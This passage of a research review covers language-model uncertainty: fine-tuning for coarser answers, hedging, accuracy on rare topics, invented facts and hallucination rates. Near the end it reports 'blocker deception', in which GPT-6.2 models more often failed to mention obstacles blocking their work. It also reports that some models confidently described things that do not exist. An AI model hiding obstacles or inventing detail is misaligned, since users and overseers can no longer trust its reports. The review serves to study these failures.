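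However, a large part of the improvement on dates came from making all answers less specific, regardless of confidence. Cutting all of Ministral's dates back to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, so many of its wrong dates had the right year. A fixed limit like this did as well as fine-tuning for LFM's dates and considerably better for Gemma's. The best evidence that fine-tuning did more than make every answer vaguer comes from Ministral's dates and from LFM's and Qwen's places, where it beat the fixed limit by more than chance would explain.

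The results also depend on the penalty for mistakes. When the researchers scored a wrong answer 0 instead of −1, fine-tuning lowered all four models' scores for places. The trained models gave less information about places but made fewer mistakes, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer is worse than none.

### Results on other subjects

Ellinger and Groh tested whether the habit carried over to three sets of questions on other subjects. For each model, they used token probabilities from before fine-tuning to identify the quarter of questions on which it was least confident and the quarter on which it was most confident. They then compared how often fine-tuning had made the answers in each quarter coarser.

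In all 12 combinations of model and question set, fine-tuning made answers coarser more often when confidence was low. The odds ratios ranged from 1.31, for LFM on the obscure facts of SimpleQA, to 11.26, for Qwen on GRANOLA-EQ. If fine-tuning made 10% of the high-confidence answers coarser, an odds ratio of 1.31 would mean that it made about 13% of the low-confidence answers coarser, and 11.26 would mean about 56%. The habit therefore carried over, but only weakly in some cases.

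The odds ratios stayed above 1 when the researchers adjusted for the length and granularity of the original answers. Four of the 24 adjusted estimates could be due to chance, and all four were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The researchers also asked whether the new answers were better than the old ones, using GRANOLA-EQ questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which had appeared in training. They preferred a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. If both answers were right, they preferred the finer one. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, made the comparisons:

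| Model | Right before | Right after | New answer preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 7% | 38% | 46% | 4% |
| Ministral | 12% | 36% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen | 20% | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| Gemma | 25% | 36% | 14% | 47% |

Gemma gave more right answers after fine-tuning, but its original answers won far more often. Before fine-tuning, it said "I don't know" to 51% of the questions and got 24% wrong. Afterwards, it abstained on only 3% and got 61% wrong. The original answer won on 1,103 questions, and on 916 of those, fine-tuning had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

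Ellinger and Groh suggest that their 80% threshold may have led Gemma to answer despite some disagreement, though they did not retrain it with another threshold. The training questions are another likely cause. Kang and colleagues found that a model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions depends on the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. Gemma could answer questions about the famous people well, so only about 2% of its training examples taught it to say "I don't know".

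Some of the newly correct answers also give very little information. Before fine-tuning, LFM named Jean Racine as the author of the *Henriade*, an epic poem by Voltaire. Afterwards, it answered "a French author", which is true and rules out most writers. But many answers were less informative than this or wrong. When the researchers compared every model with a stock reply such as "an author", which they counted as correct, the stock reply won more often than it lost.

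### When the samples share a mistake

Agreement among samples shows which answer a model tends to give, and that answer may be false. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898. The original model gave the date as 29 January 1898, and the fine-tuned one answered "1898". Fine-tuning removed the day, which the samples didn't support, but kept the wrong year, which they all supported. Even a rule that required all 20 answers to agree would have accepted 1898.

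A second model could catch some of these mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer to a question every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. They used this difference to improve an error detector based on a model's internal state. Adding a second model's internal state raised the detector's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated mistakes on science questions. A training rule could similarly require two unrelated models to give the same year, though this would also discard years that only one of them gets right.

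When a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers may be more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared wrong answers from two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so agreement did not necessarily become a worse sign of correctness overall. The study used mathematics and exam questions, and Ellinger and Groh switched reasoning off where they could. The 16-out-of-20 rule would therefore need retesting before anyone used it on dates from a reasoning model.

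### Whether a reader can use the result

Fine-tuning can make coarser answers more common when a model is unsure, but that doesn't make them easy to interpret. The odds ratios compare each new answer with the same model's answer before fine-tuning, which a user never sees. The original Gemma said that the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991. The fine-tuned version said "in April 1991", which is correct, since Lean died on the 16th. But a user who reads only "in April 1991" can't tell whether the model was unsure of the day or was being brief.

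The same is true of "1879". For someone from the ancient world, a coarse date may also mean that no historian knows the exact one. Ellinger and Groh's trained models tended to give shorter answers, which makes brevity an even more plausible explanation. Unlike Grice's traveller, a user could rule out such explanations only after learning that this particular model always gives the most exact date it can support. Gemma's results show that this would be hard to guarantee.

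The simplest solution is for the model to say why it stopped at the year, as in "He was born in 1879, but I'm not sure of the exact date." The answer keeps the part the model can support, and the hedge shows that the day is missing because of doubt. Ellinger and Groh suggest that future work combine less specific claims with hedges that express confidence in the information that remains. A hedge of that kind, such as "probably in 1879", expresses doubt about the year but doesn't explain why the day is missing, so a model may need both kinds.

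In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) prefer less precise claims to hedged ones. They argue that hedges like "likely" and "I guess" are ambiguous and that hedged statements are awkward for other software to use, whereas an imprecise claim is clear. They trained a small Llama model to broaden claims when it needed to be more certain. At a moderate level of confidence, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994", which is clear. But at a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is harder to interpret than "likely".

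Their argument is stronger for software than for people. A program that needs only a year can use "1879" without an explanation of why the day is missing, but a person deciding whether to look up the date is better off knowing that the model was unsure of it.

Selective Abstraction could easily provide this information, because the software records every claim it broadens. Goren and colleagues recommend disclosing such changes when mistakes would have serious consequences, but their edited biographies don't mark them. A fine-tuned model keeps no such record, but researchers could add the explanation to its training examples, since the 20 samples show when the answers agreed on the year and disagreed on the day. The model would then learn to write "1879, but I'm not sure of the exact date" in those cases, and just "1879" when asked only for the year.

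## Rare topics and answers that get worse without looking worse

A warning such as "I'm not sure of the exact date" matters most on questions about rare topics. Models make many more mistakes on these questions, but their answers are nearly as long and contain nearly as many factual claims.

### Why knowledge thins out

Most topics are obscure. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 41,000 rivers have a page on English Wikipedia, and that the 81 most popular received a third of those pages' views in 2024. Training text is probably similarly lopsided, with a lot about the Yangtze and very little about the Pequonnock River in Connecticut.

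In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted, for each question in several trivia sets, the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more of these documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better, but the researchers estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rare facts. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues also found that models were more accurate on more popular subjects. They used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views.

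Models have since learned far more rare facts. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that this accounts for most of the improvement on factual questions, and that models have improved much less at recognizing which facts they lack. If they are right, a newer model knows more answers but gives the user little more warning when it doesn't know one.

On rarer topics, there may be almost no knowledge of the right answer to recover. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident mistakes by small models and ranked every possible next token by probability to see where the right answer came. On the fairly common facts of TriviaQA, the right answer's median rank was 5 or 6, so it was often near the top. On PopQA, which covers rarer facts, the median rank was 16 for Qwen-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B. For Mistral, about 35% of the right answers were outside the 100 most likely tokens.

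A model's probabilities change on rare topics. *TailNLG* (2026) found that models had higher perplexity on rare subjects than on well-known ones, although unusual names are hard to predict whatever a model knows about them. Someone who sees only the finished answer can't see these probabilities.

### How answers change as topics get rarer

Much of the research on this question uses FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a text into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. The original test used 183 people, some famous and some obscure. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) used the same rarity labels and found that Llama 3.1 70B wrote much less accurate biographies of obscure people than of famous ones. That result doesn't show whether the biographies of obscure people were also shorter or less detailed.

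Braslavski and colleagues measured both. They had three models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, which they sorted into three levels of popularity by page views. These are GPT-5's averages in English for the most popular and the rarest topics:

| Topic | Sentences, popular / rare | Facts, popular / rare | Facts supported by the topic's Wikipedia page, popular / rare |
|---|---|---|---|
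| Rivers | 11.8 / 9.6 | 30.0 / 27.2 | 74% / 50% |
| Natural disasters | 12.8 / 11.0 | 25.2 / 25.1 | 88% / 63% |
| Car models | 11.8 / 11.8 | 27.0 / 26.7 | 77% / 63% |

By these averages, an answer about a popular river contains about 22 supported and 8 unsupported facts, and an answer about a rare river contains about 14 of each. The answer about the rare river has only 9% fewer facts in total, but about three quarters more unsupported ones. Two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also gave 8% to 9% fewer facts about rare rivers, and the share of those facts that Wikipedia supported was less than half as large as for popular rivers.

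An unsupported fact may still be true but missing from the page, because pages about rare rivers are usually short. When the researchers also checked the facts against Wikipedia search results, GPT-5's drop on rivers shrank from 24 percentage points to 13. However, a separate check on the rivers' lengths confirms that the answers got worse. GPT-5's typical error rose from 51 km for the most popular rivers to 99 km for the rarest, even though popular rivers are generally longer. The test excludes the most obscure topics because the researchers left out those with very short Wikipedia pages.

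The number of facts can stay the same while the facts become more generic. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall, localized flooding and gusty winds. The checker found support for all three claims, but a model could write the same about almost any tropical storm. Braslavski and colleagues also found that models used a less varied vocabulary for rare disasters and rivers, though the difference was slight for cars. The models may have relied more on stock phrases, but nobody could detect that from a single answer.

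GPT-5 may also have left out some facts that it was unsure of. The researchers could compare the stated length with the recorded one for 507 rare rivers in Qwen's answers but only 420 in GPT-5's. GPT-5 therefore seems to have omitted the length more often, unless it gave some lengths in a form that the researchers' software missed.

This is the most direct evidence on how answers change as topics get rarer, and it shows only a small change in length or number of facts. But GPT-5 dates from 2025 and the other two models are older, so current models may behave differently.

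### When the prompt allows a short answer

The results look different when the prompt tells a model that it may say little. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list every fact they knew about a subject. *Precision* is the share of the listed facts that Wikipedia or other web pages supported. *Recall* here is the share of the facts in those sources that the model listed. The researchers compared three models on 600 subjects, using the number of statements on Wikidata as the measure of popularity:

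| Model | Precision, rare / middle / popular | Recall, rare / middle / popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% / 64% / 62% | 34% / 34% / 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% / 43% / 48% | 35% / 37% / 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% / 43% / 43% | 9% / 9% / 9% |

GPT-5.4's facts were slightly more reliable for rare subjects than for popular ones, the opposite of what Braslavski and colleagues found for GPT-5. The prompt may be part of the reason. It said that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one only 5 or 10, and that the model should return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. When the researchers varied such numbers, the average length of GPT-5.4's lists ranged from 11 to 33 facts.

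DeepSeek received the same prompt, and its precision still fell on rare subjects. A prompt that allows short answers therefore doesn't ensure that a model will leave out details it would get wrong. The two studies also used different subjects, sources and checkers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

### Invented detail and thin answers

An answer about a rare topic can include invented details or leave out most of what the user needs. One of Giordano and Razniewski's examples, the Donald L. Conner House, shows both problems. GPT-5.4 wrongly named Bruce Goff as the architect and Norman, Oklahoma, as the location. Claude Opus 4.6 listed only five facts and omitted the architect, address and construction date. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied all three.

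To study invention directly, the researchers asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes". The right response was an empty list:

| Model | Non-existent subjects it described | Average facts about each of these | Average facts per real subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 45 | 37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-5.4's invented lists were about half as long as its usual ones, so a short list was some sign that the model had made it up. The other two models wrote at least as much about things that don't exist as about things that do. A few very long lists may have raised DeepSeek's averages, since it once gave 695 facts about a single subject.

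A thin answer is harder to catch by checking facts, because everything in it may be true. It may also be thin for reasons other than missing knowledge. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.6 listed an average of 11 facts per subject and returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects. At high effort, it listed an average of 23 facts and returned nothing for 15 subjects. Precision fell from 71% to 54%, which implies an average of about five more supported facts and seven more unsupported ones per subject. The low-effort lists had therefore left out facts that the model could state correctly.

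GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made the model less likely to discuss people. If so, a user would be wrong to take an empty list as a sign that the model lacked information about the person.

A new model can also give less complete answers than the one before it. In a smaller test of nine OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 had the highest precision, at 86%, but its recall was only 17%, a sharp drop from GPT-5.1. A user who switched to it would have seen few mistakes and might not have noticed how much was missing.

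### How often models guess

Current models differ widely in how often they invent an answer when they don't know one. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is:

rate = wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

The denominator includes questions that the model declined. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November results for OpenAI's models, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the same firm, covers the others in October:

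| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The 59% rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly. A model with a lower rate can still give users a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 40, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 60. The first has a rate of 60% and the second 40%, but 24 of the first model's 84 answers are wrong (29%), compared with 24 of the second model's 64 (38%).

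A low rate still matters for silent degradation, because users can see the gap in a model's knowledge when it declines a question. Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best overall result on AA-Omniscience in October, so its low rate did not come simply from declining nearly everything. Many tests encourage guessing by giving no credit for declining to answer, but Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy on these questions and another 5% on avoiding wrong guesses.

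The published rates don't separate hedged guesses from unhedged ones, or show how detailed the wrong answers were. They also cover all the questions together, so they can't show whether a model guesses more on the rarest topics.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to admit uncertainty or missing knowledge when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say so instead of presenting a weaker answer as its best. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. It roughly ranks outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

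Both documents clearly count confidently invented detail as a failure, but they are less clear about answers with little detail. OpenAI's ranking has no separate category for an answer that is true and unhedged but says very little. Anthropic's rule about weaker answers mainly covers a model that deliberately holds back, and a model with little knowledge may be giving the best answer it can. The general request to admit missing knowledge still applies, but the model has to recognize that something is missing.

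Models sometimes fail to report a problem they have encountered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

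Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one part of a coding test because it more often omitted key facts from its answers.

These results come from work with files and code, so they don't measure what the models do on rare topics. A missing fact could be harder to disclose than a missing file, because it may not leave a record, such as an error message, that the model can report. Yona, Geva and Matias cite research in which training taught models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but did not lead them to admit hallucinations. Instructions to report obstacles may therefore work better than instructions to report gaps in knowledge.

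### What a short answer is worth

Even if a model wrote shorter answers on rare topics, readers could learn little from the length of a single answer. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 80 are on common topics and 20 are on rare ones. The model gets 90% of the common questions right and 30% of the rare ones. It gives short answers to 20% of the common questions and 60% of the rare ones. Within each group, short and long answers are equally accurate.

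| | Common questions | Rare questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 16 | 12 | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Long answers | 64 | 8 | 60 of 72 (83%) |

Long answers are right more often than short ones, but the difference is too small to rely on. Rare questions are three times as likely to get a short answer, but there are four times as many common questions, so 16 of the 28 short answers are about common topics and 12 are about rare ones. Of these, 90% of the common answers and 30% of the rare ones are right, which makes 18 in total. A reader who distrusted every short answer would reject those 18 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones, and would still accept the 12 long answers that are wrong.

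The eight long answers about rare topics are the most misleading. Only 30% of them are right, but a reader who judged by length would expect 83%.

The example probably overstates how useful length is, since GPT-5's answers about rare topics were nearly as long as its answers about popular ones. If the model gave short answers to 30% of questions about rare topics instead of 60%, short answers would be right 74% of the time and long ones 79%.

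Now suppose that the model adds a notice to its answers about rare topics, such as "I know little about this river, so please check the details." The next table compares short length with a perfect notice, which appears on every rare answer and no common one, and with an imperfect notice, which appears on 80% of rare answers and 5% of common ones:

| Warning sign | Answers with the sign | Wrong answers among them | AUROC |
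|---|---|---|---|
| Short length | 28 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Imperfect notice | 20 | about 12 | 0.71 |
| Perfect notice | 20 | 14 | 0.78 |

A reader with time to check 20 answers would find 14 of the 22 mistakes by following the perfect notice, about 12 by following the imperfect one, about 7 by checking only short answers, and about 4 by checking at random. Even the perfect notice doesn't show which answers on rare topics are wrong, and it misses the eight mistakes on common topics.

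A reader who already knew which topics were rare wouldn't need the notice, but a topic's rarity is often hard to judge. People who live beside a small river may know it well without realizing how little has been written about it, or that it shares its name with a better-known river. English Wikipedia has pages on eight Colorado Rivers, and a model asked about the one in Argentina could give accurate facts about the wrong river.

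The notice also has to appear on the answers that need it, and the test with non-existent subjects showed that models differ greatly in how well they recognize that a subject is unfamiliar.
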